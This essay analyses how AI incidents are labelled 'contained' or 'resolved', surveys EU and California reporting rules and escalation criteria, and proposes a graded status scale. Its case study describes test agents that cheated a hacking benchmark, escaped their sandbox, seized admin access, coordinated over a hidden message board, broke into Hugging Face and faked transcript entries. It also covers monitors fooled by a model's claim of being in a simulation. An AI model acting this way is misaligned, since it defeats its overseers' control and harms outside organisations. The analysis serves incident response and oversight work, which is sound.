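Ordinary escalation rules work badly here. A rule that triggers whenever harm spreads across borders would trigger every day. Officials who responded each time would soon stop taking it seriously, but if they ignored it, they would miss a harm that might affect hundreds of thousands of people.

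Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes instead. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI reports the share of weekly users who show certain risk factors, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations with "disempowerment potential", which was severe in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Nobody can combine or compare these figures. Developers would then need to measure continuously rather than publish occasional snapshots, as they do now. Finally, someone would have to set tolerances so that a sudden spike, a sustained rise or crossing a fixed threshold leads to action.

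Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, 0.07% of them (490,000) show signs of crisis, and the company tolerates a rise of up to 10% in that rate. If the rate grows by 5% every quarter and the company compares each quarter only with the one before, the rise never exceeds the limit, although the rate is 80% higher after three years. If the company compared each quarter with the original rate, the rise would exceed the limit in the second quarter.

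An overall rate can also hide who is affected. If 35 million of those users are teenagers and the rate doubles only among them, the total rises by 24,500 people, or 5%. That is within the tolerance, so the company would need a separate tolerance for teenagers to catch the increase.

"Resolved" means the cause is gone, normal operation is back and nobody needs to do anything more. A standing condition meets none of these tests. Some users would show signs of crisis even if they had never opened a chatbot, so the number of such cases won't reach zero, and it is hard to tell which ones the chatbot caused. "Within tolerance" is a more accurate label. Similarly, the rule for the Nigerian meningitis outbreak required cases to stay below a threshold but didn't require them to stop.

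People may mistake "within tolerance" for "acceptable". Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories and monitoring, developers will in effect set their own baselines. A company whose product has always harmed many people would start with a high baseline and could keep harming the same number without triggering a response.

An incident can also worsen an existing condition, as the GPT-4o update did. OpenAI could end the extra flattery by restoring the earlier version and eventually call that incident resolved. The ordinary level of flattery remained, along with whatever harm it does to people who ask ChatGPT for personal advice. The kind of monitoring Gomez and colleagues propose might have caught the update sooner, but OpenAI would first have needed to measure flattery routinely to have a baseline for comparison.

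## When an autonomous agent counts as contained: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the weeks around the break-in, OpenAI repeatedly had to decide whether to let the agents run, stop them or start them again. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

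The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and used login details left exposed online. OpenAI was running the test without some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

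OpenAI didn't give each stage a status, so the third column shows what each decision implied.

| Date | What happened | Implied status | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue | No incident | Agents had become administrators of the package service the day before |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the service offline, then rebuilt it | Contained | The rebuilt service had other flaws |
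| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | Resolved | Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut them off on the 13th | Contained at Hugging Face, no incident at OpenAI | Agents were still active inside OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published a notice | Attacker removed, effect on data unknown | The attackers were OpenAI's test agents |
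| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests | Under investigation | Agents had got further into OpenAI's network than before |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked the test and cut off outside network access | Containment under way | The two companies were investigating the same incident |
| 23 July | OpenAI had locked down the model weights and believed all work with that model family had stopped | Contained | Another version was still in use |
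| 29 July | OpenAI found that version and shut it down | Contained, with a corrected scope | OpenAI had reported no further versions by late August |

### One closed route

The staff who handled the alert on 27 June linked it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. They still advised that the run didn't need to stop. That advice is easier to understand for a hacking test, since the test itself produces traffic that looks like an attack. But the agents kept their administrator access for more than a week.

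OpenAI next stepped in because the agents' activity brought the service down late on 4 July. Responders looking into the outage found an administrator account that shouldn't have been there. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators and switched to a rebuilt copy.

The service worked again, so the incident was resolved as an outage, but it wasn't even contained as an agent incident. Responders had closed the route they knew about, which is like finishing one stretch of a control line, and agents then got out through a separate flaw in the same service.

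Some people at OpenAI already had information that might have changed the response. One team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and the on-call staff had seen the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI mostly agrees. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have. The blog post's wording seems fairer, since staff had identified the message board eight days before the service went offline.

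### Restarting before anyone knew the scope

OpenAI resumed its tests two days after taking the service offline. The earliest runs in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by METR, which evaluates AI models, began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July, but this didn't show that other requests would fail.

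OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant. Staff could have read many of the messages before restarting, because OpenAI had kept the old service's storage, which presumably still held them. That would have delayed tests OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, but these agents had already taken over the service once.

The rebuild had cleared the old message board, but it couldn't change the models. The model that did most of the damage, a research model OpenAI never intended to release, had trained while agents could use the old board and reach the internet. By the evening of 8 July, its agents had set up a new board. Even if OpenAI had repaired the service perfectly, it would still have been running agents inclined to look for another way out.

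According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be right, since the agents were working toward a better test score. But they worked around each barrier they met, so responders needed to treat the case as adversarial regardless of motive. Under Gruetzemacher's rule for such cases, OpenAI needed to verify that a restart was safe, and on 7 July nobody had the information to do so.

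### What the agents left behind

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack faded only partly because of Hugging Face's response. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and that all eleven agents it ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped by then. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Someone watching only the level of activity could easily have credited the whole decline to the response.

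On 13 July agents also regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service. They left key material and code in a part of its storage that other agents could read. Six days later, agents in a separate test run found this material and used it to gain administrator access again. These agents ran on a different internal model.

OpenAI could therefore have shut down every agent that attacked Hugging Face and still had an incident. As with the embers at Lahaina and the source code stolen from LastPass, the danger outlasted the activity that created it. Some agents had also set up programs to send information back to the message board after the agents had stopped. Responders have to stop such programs and rotate secrets before they call an agent incident contained.

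The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and created another administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

OpenAI dates its first containment measures to 20 July, although it had begun stopping runs the day before. On the 20th it blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied outside network access to every workload in that research environment. The later date is reasonable because these measures, unlike the repair on 5 July, didn't depend on knowing which route the agents would try.

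Three days later OpenAI believed that all work with that family of models had stopped, and on 25 July it ended training and use of models derived from the main one. The version it found on 29 July had little traffic, and OpenAI doesn't report that it attacked anything. The network restrictions may well have contained it the whole time. But OpenAI had wrongly believed for six days that it had shut down the whole family, which is a good reason for companies to include in a notice how they searched for copies as well as how many they found.

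### Two companies, two sets of systems

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its notice of 16 July, didn't use the word "contained", but a customer could tell from it which work was finished and which wasn't. The company had closed the flaws the attacker used to get in, "eradicated" the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had begun replacing other secrets as a precaution, and was still assessing whether the attacker had reached customers' or partners' data.

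Others described the attack as contained. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed "catching and containing" an attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and wrote that Hugging Face had "detected and contained" the agent. Later in the same post, OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face "had already begun containment" when the companies' teams made contact, so the post leaves it unclear whether containment was finished.

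If "contained" applied only to Hugging Face's own systems, it was probably accurate by 16 July. But neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew where the attack had come from, and the agents' test environment was still running. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Until then, neither company could have established that the whole incident was contained. Hugging Face could lock the agents out but couldn't stop them from running. OpenAI could do that, but it couldn't inspect Hugging Face's servers.

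### How the known scope grew

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July named only Hugging Face as a victim. In an update a week later, OpenAI added four accounts on four other services and a few more accounts that agents had used during other tests. Agents had used one of the four to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. By late August OpenAI had traced the agents' messages back to 12 May, and their first stray file on the package service to 20 April.

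The number of agents became clear only gradually. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. They then found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied many more transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300.

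METR concluded from these that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended all the agents to work in isolation from one another.

METR also measured how complete its evidence was. It picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the agent behind each one, and found a likely source for 99. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Companies usually qualify the scope of an incident with "as far as we know", and a check like this gives readers an estimate of how much of the activity the investigators saw.

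The review is strong evidence that the incident was at least as large as reported, but weaker evidence that it was no larger. It covers events only up to 13 July, so it leaves out the deeper break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, and it doesn't assess OpenAI's repairs. The reviewers couldn't read a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. About 7% of the agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

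### Anthropic's search for other cases

A company that finds one escaped agent also has to check whether others escaped. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

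That selection was too narrow. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in another set of tests with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

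Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but fairly easy check, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Claude may also misjudge some transcripts. In an Anthropic test, a separate set of monitors that read models' reasoning would have missed the worst of the four incidents, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The wider search caught that incident but could have missed a similar one.

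Even so, Anthropic's account is much more informative than a statement that it knows of no other incidents, because it describes what Anthropic searched, how it searched and what the first attempt missed. If Anthropic had stopped searching in July, it could sincerely have reported no further cases and been wrong.

### OpenAI's rules for stopping and restarting

After the intrusion, OpenAI began adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. According to OpenAI, the procedure will list behaviour that staff must escalate, such as trying to get past a boundary or coordinating with agents in other runs without permission. It will also specify which teams respond and who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve a restart.

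The most specific change is a time limit for responding to alerts. Monitors now read models' written reasoning and actions during many more of OpenAI's tests and training runs, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

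On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. The rule would probably have stopped that run, provided the alert counted as severe, because staff had already confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July, a limit of 30 minutes from the 12:03 alert would have paused the tests about two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

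The two periods add up to an hour, which could still be too long. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted data from one of its servers. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. In August it was still building tools that would let staff halt every test of a given kind at once, and that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

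OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different.

The rules for restarting are less developed. OpenAI decides case by case which work may resume, subject to restrictions on networks and monitoring, and will specify who approves it. It hasn't published what evidence the approver must have. A named approver who knew only that the service was working again might have made the same decision on 7 July. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its barriers continuously. It could require that those attacks fail, and that staff cancel every credential the earlier agents could have kept, before anyone restarts the agents.

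## What AI incident laws and reporting forms ask about status

OpenAI notified European authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research non-profit GovAI. It didn't have to report the intrusion in California. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

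A reporting threshold determines whether a regulator gets a report. The regulator also needs to know whether the incident is still going on, but most of the rules do little to ensure that it finds out.

| | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, with draft guidance and form | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the company's model | Death or other serious harm involving a high-risk AI system | A "critical safety incident", which in most categories requires harm |
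| **First report due** | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | 2, 10 or 15 days after the company learns of the incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| **Updates** | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Follow-up and final reports, on dates the company proposes | Optional |
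| **Field for current status** | No, only an end date and a description of the response | No, only the type of report and the actions taken | No |
| **"Contained", "mitigated" or "resolved" defined** | "Resolved" only | Not among the guidance's definitions | Not in the reporting section |

Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to incident records could check whether the incidents a developer had closed stayed closed.

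### When an incident is "resolved" in the EU

The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies with the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has put online, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

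The reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Hugging Face locked out the last agents on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July. If the five-day limit applied, OpenAI's report was due on 25 July, twelve days after Hugging Face had dealt with the attack on its own systems.

The first report covers the incident's start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and anything the company thinks regulators should do. The company can include its analysis of the cause in a later report. While the incident is unresolved, the company must update the information at least every four weeks.

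The code's glossary defines a resolved incident as one for which the company "adopted corrective measures" to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. The definition doesn't require the measures to have worked. If OpenAI had treated its agents' takeover of the package service as a reportable incident, it could arguably have called the incident resolved on 7 July, hours before agents got back onto the internet.

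"Adopted" is also vague enough to give a company some choice over its deadlines. Suppose a company learns on 1 March 2027 that its model helped an intruder break into a hospital's network. It files its first report on 6 March, the last day allowed. Managers approve a new classifier on 10 March, engineers have it running in every product by 24 March, and outside testers confirm on 21 April that it works.

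| The company counts measures as adopted when | Resolved on | Updates due before then | Final report due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers approve the classifier | 10 March | None | 9 May |
| Every product runs it | 24 March | None | 23 May |
| Outside testers confirm that it works | 21 April | One, by 3 April | 20 June |

The final deadline varies by six weeks between rows, although the facts are the same in each. If the company chooses the earliest date, the regulator may hear nothing for 64 days after the first report. For two weeks of that time the classifier isn't running everywhere, and for another four weeks nobody outside the company has tested it.

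If the company counts from an early event, it avoids an update, but its full cause analysis is due sooner. A company that would rather delay the analysis can keep the incident unresolved and send a short update every four weeks. Either way, a regulator that saw only the word "resolved" would not know which event the company had counted from.

The code's reporting measures include no procedure for reopening an incident. If similar incidents happen during the reporting period, the company may add them to its reports on the first one. If the hospital's intruder gets around the classifier in August, after the final report, the company would presumably file a new incident and leave the March one marked as resolved.

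The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025. Its fields follow the code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal remarks in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Such a field would be a useful addition, but it would not show the status of the incident itself.

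### Article 73 and changes to a faulty system

Article 73 requires reports only from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people's credit. It was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the changes received final approval in June, and Mills' *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026) gives the new date for standalone systems as 2 December 2027. The reporting duty presumably starts in practice on that date.

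In the European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a company marks its report as initial, follow-up, final, or initial and final combined, and gives the expected date of any further report. Other boxes cover the number of users affected, the remedial actions and the investigations still to come. The company also states whether its risk assessment is still adequate, which is the closest entry on the form to a judgement about the future.

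A company could fill in every box without revealing whether the harm had stopped. It could list "We retrained the model" as a remedial action even if the new model behaved no better. The label "final" can also mislead, as it can on the ICS-209 form for a wildfire.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule could complicate containment. The guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the alterations to consider.

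Suppose a recruitment tool has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity. The employer can stop using the tool at once, which contains the problem and leaves the evidence intact. If the provider instead replaces the model overnight, investigators may never be able to reproduce the fault. As worded, the rule restricts investigations rather than emergency repairs, but a cautious provider would notify the authorities before doing either. It doesn't have to wait for their permission, so the delay should be short. Keeping an untouched copy of the old model and its logs would also help.

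One Article 73 trigger is a disruption of critical infrastructure, which counts as a serious incident only if it is serious and irreversible. The guidance's examples include patient records that nobody can reliably restore and a power substation that would take years to replace. Engineers often won't know whether a disruption is irreversible within the two-day deadline, so the guidance tells providers to send an initial report if they are unsure. That seems right, because a provider that waited to find out would report too late for anyone to help limit the damage.

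### California's emergency office

SB 53 requires a form with four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. If it reports on day 15 that it has contained an incident and finds out on day 40 that it hasn't, the law doesn't require it to correct the report.

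This is much weaker than the duty to send updates under CIRCIA, the American cybersecurity law.

Cal OES, the office that receives California's AI incident reports, also coordinates the state's response to wildfires, but its AI reporting shows little influence from that work. The reporting portal's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, places the portal under the office's cybersecurity centre. None of the four items in an AI report resembles a wildfire report's boxes for percent contained, current threats or expected spread. The team on a large wildfire reports every day until the fire is contained, while an AI developer may report only once.

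The law sets only the minimum contents of the form, so the office could probably add a question about status without new legislation. Some of its staff already know how such a question works for fires.

Outsiders would not see the answers, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Some secrecy is sensible because a report may describe a weakness that attackers can still exploit, but publishing the number of reported incidents still open at the end of the year would help them very little.

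### What companies reported in 2026

OpenAI also filed a serious incident report in Europe after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event doesn't obviously meet the AI Act's definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working. A Commission spokesperson said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. The Commission didn't disclose when the report arrived or which rule it came under, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

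In another case, the Commission knew of the RubyGems incident but had no formal report of it from OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face case reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

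By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The first two questions concern scope. Because the Commission had to ask them separately, months later, it can't have had a reliable picture of the incidents' status in the meantime.

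Regulators also hear little about near misses. Under the EU's code, companies consider near misses in their own risk assessments, but a near miss alone doesn't require a report. GovAI wants mandatory reports to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that regulators require a plan to fix each failure and then check that the company has carried it out. These checks would improve the accuracy of "resolved" more than a better definition would, because someone outside the company would verify the fix.

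### The OECD framework and public databases

The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria that countries can adopt and adapt to their own rules. It isn't a law, so it sets no deadline of its own. According to Perset and colleagues, the criteria should help policymakers understand incidents, identify high-risk systems, assess current and emerging risks, and evaluate AI's effects on people and the planet. Governments can do all of this with incidents that ended long ago, and the stated aims don't include following an incident that is still spreading.

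The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects news reports about an alleged harm and records who developed and deployed the system and who suffered the harm. Readers can learn what happened but often have to search the news reports for any sign that the harm has stopped. Gomez and colleagues mention that researchers have introduced labels for how confident an editor is that AI caused a harm. An archive could add a similar label for how confident its editors are that the harm has ended, with the date of the last check. Volunteers would struggle to keep thousands of entries current, but readers who saw an old date would know not to rely on the label.

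### A test of eight escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a set of rules would bring the right incidents to international attention. They started with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria:

1. **Cause.** AI played a causal part in the incident.
2. **Scope.** No existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
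3. **Immediate escalation.** A model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights have got out, or its developer has lost control of it. These cases escalate even if nobody has been harmed.
4. **Pattern.** Incidents with the same root cause within a set period count as one.
5. **Harm.** The harm falls into a recognised category and is severe or catastrophic.
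6. **Spread across borders.** Containing the incident requires countries to work together.
7. **Irreversible harm.** Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss.** A narrowly avoided incident has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries may share.

An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues applied the rules to ten incidents, using evidence available at the time, and identified the result for each, the criterion at which it was reached, and the evidence for it. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

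| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | The state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude; Grok's images; psychological harm from chatbots; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a network of websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
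| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The rules worked best on sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause, such as the hacking campaign, and less well on harm that builds up from many small events. Neither the images nor the psychological harm was severe enough in any single category under the scale's written descriptions, but assessors escalated both cases because the fourth criterion let them add the events together. Those two results depended on a judgement that the combined harm was severe, and another assessor could have followed the written descriptions and escalated neither case.

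Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that assessors might disagree and that ten incidents can't represent every risk. They also designed the rules they tested, so the results are better evidence of where such rules fail than of how well these would work for a regulator.

Their third criterion would fill a large gap in existing law. It resembles the World Health Organization's list of diseases that a country must report from the first case. An intrusion by agents that had escaped their developer's control would presumably be escalated under it, whatever the damage, whereas the Hugging Face case fell below California's threshold. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, which may happen long afterwards and where the developer cannot observe it.

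Status plays a small part in the test. The sixth criterion includes whether containment is feasible, but only to decide whether other countries need to help. Assessors don't have to record whether anyone has contained the incident. That omission matters for the exposed database, from which security researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. The actual harm was low, and the alert was based on what an attacker could have done with the tokens. If the platform had already cancelled them all, much of that danger would have been gone.

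### Four layers of recovery

The seventh criterion comes closer to describing status. In it, assessors work through the four layers of recovery, from containment to the state of society. Gomez and colleagues leave the full description to a companion paper, but the Hugging Face intrusion gives an idea of what each layer could involve.

| Layer | What it could mean | In the Hugging Face intrusion |
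|---|---|---|
| Containment | The incident has stopped spreading | OpenAI blocked the test and cut off outside network access on 20 July |
| Control | People can again direct or stop the system | OpenAI shut down the last version it had found on 29 July |
| Technical state | Machines, data and credentials are sound again | Hugging Face had rebuilt its affected machines by 16 July |
| Societal state | The people and institutions affected have recovered | No clear date |

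The dates don't follow the order of the four layers. Hugging Face had repaired its machines before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, let alone stopped them. The layers make sense as a sequence for one company's systems, but when an incident involves more than one company, one may be finishing its repairs before another has started containment. "Restoring control" also means something different from calling a fire controlled, because a company can regain the ability to stop its agents without having checked that its barriers will hold the next time it runs them.

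The societal layer is the hardest to complete, and companies can do the least about it. Even if X repaired every safeguard on Grok, the women in the existing pictures would still be harmed by them. The draft Article 73 form has no box for reporting that harm separately from the technical repairs. A company could truthfully list its fixes and tick "Final", and the regulator could wrongly assume that the harm to people had ended too.

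## A graded status scale for AI incidents

A status box on an AI incident form needs a scale. No published scale seems to grade how far responders have stopped a single AI incident, though several works come close.

### Published scales that come close

The scale nearest in form has six phases, which Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted from disease surveillance in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. A type of incident starts at "no evidenced occurrence", becomes rare, may expand rapidly, and may then become endemic, meaning it keeps happening at a high rate. If countermeasures work, it moves to "endemic and mitigated" and perhaps to "rare and mitigated", but it can move back if a countermeasure stops working. A panel of experts declares the phase after adjusting the number of incidents for how much people use the technology.

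These phases describe a whole class of events, such as deepfake fraud. Such fraud could still be endemic after the police have stopped one gang, so a bank that the gang had targeted would learn little from the phase.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, do assess single incidents. They use the full version of the four layers of recovery, which are containment, control, the technical state and the state of society. Assessors score each layer from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). They can usually judge containment within hours and control within days or weeks, but the technical state may take months and the state of society years. The scores help a government decide whether to call other countries. They measure whether people *can* undo the harm, so an incident that a company could halt but hasn't yet would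 score near 0 on containment.

Gomez and colleagues also describe a scale from The Future Society, a policy organisation. The scale runs from AI incident to AI emergency to AI crisis, and an "incident" is limited in scope, contained and recoverable. This definition combines status with severity, so the scale has no obvious place for a minor fault that is still spreading.

Some other documents ask for an incident's status but don't grade containment. RadarFirst's *Creating a Defensible AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) lists "mitigation status" among the facts a company should collect at the start. A log template in the AI Council Toolkit offers "Open / Investigating / Resolved / Closed", but none of these options distinguishes an incident that has stopped spreading from one that hasn't. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose clears up one ambiguity in the European form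 by defining the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning. Harm can continue after that day, and the template has no field for current status.

### Six levels

The scale below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It draws on the wildfire, epidemic and cybersecurity definitions and on what went wrong when people relied on them. The first five levels run from worst to best, and "moving down" means going back to a worse level. The sixth is for problems beyond the reporting organisation's reach.

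| Level | Test for entering it | Evidence required | Who may declare it | What a reader may safely do | What forces a reopening or a move down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not contained** | New harm is still appearing, or nobody knows whether it is | One credible report | Anyone on duty at the organisation | Assume the problem could reach you, and protect yourself now | Nothing, as this is the lowest level |
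| **Partly contained** | A named barrier blocks at least one route, but another is open or nobody has looked for others | A list of blocked, open and unsearched routes | The response team | Rely only on the parts that the notice lists as blocked | The last working barrier fails |
| **Contained** | A named barrier blocks every known route, staff have searched for others, and they expect it to hold | A test of the barrier and a description of the search | One named incident lead, for the organisation's own systems | Relax emergency measures against new harm from those systems, but keep guarding against anything already taken or sent | Harm gets past the barrier, staff find a route or copy they had missed, or someone loosens the barrier |
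| **Controlled** | The barrier has withstood foreseeable attempts to get past it, and staff have removed anything left behind that could restart the incident | Results from a tester outside the team that made the fix | The incident lead, with the tester's written agreement | Return to normal use | Someone gets past the barrier, or a changed model or barrier goes live without a new test |
| **Closed** | The incident is resolved, and a watch period has passed without a new case | A record of what staff searched during the watch, and a list of any harm that remains | A manager outside the response team, or a regulator if the harm is severe | Stop following the incident | A new case has the same cause, or staff discover an old one after the watch began |
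| **Not containable by the reporter** | The problem is spreading where the reporting organisation can't stop it | An account of what got out, why the organisation can't reach it and who might | The organisation, as soon as it knows | Protect your own systems without waiting for the organisation | Someone gains the means to stop it, and then reports a status of their own |

Each label covers one organisation's systems, so an incident that reaches two companies needs a status from each. "Closed" adds the watch period to the requirements for "resolved", and some incidents will never reach it. For example, a jailbreak that a classifier blocks may stay at "controlled" for as long as the model is in use, because the model itself still has the weakness. The scale also leaves out standing conditions, such as psychological harm from chatbots, because they have no last case to wait for.

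"Not containable by the reporter", which does not rank below "not contained", usually appears beside another level because the organisation still has to report on the systems it can reach. The developer of a faulty open-weight model might write "contained on our own service, not containable by us elsewhere".

In some cases no company could report a better status. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running locally, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer couldn't switch it off, and the owner of each device would have to block it.

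A company could abuse this level by claiming that it can't reach a problem when the remedy is merely expensive, so it must give its reason in the table. It could validly say that it can't withdraw copies people have downloaded, but not that it would lose customers if it checked their identities.

### Reasons for the rules

A notice has to name the barrier because barriers fail in different ways. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of real responses to AI incidents, separates restrictions on what a system can do from limits on where people use it. A hospital with a faulty triage tool could disable the ranking feature, or leave it on and stop using the tool in the emergency department. Either could contain the incident, but the second fails as soon as someone in another department opens the tool.

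Naming the barrier also shows when containment ends. If the barrier is an off switch, containment ends when someone turns the system back on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay there until people have verified that the threat is gone. A company could do the same after a smaller incident and keep the label "contained" while the system runs in safe mode.

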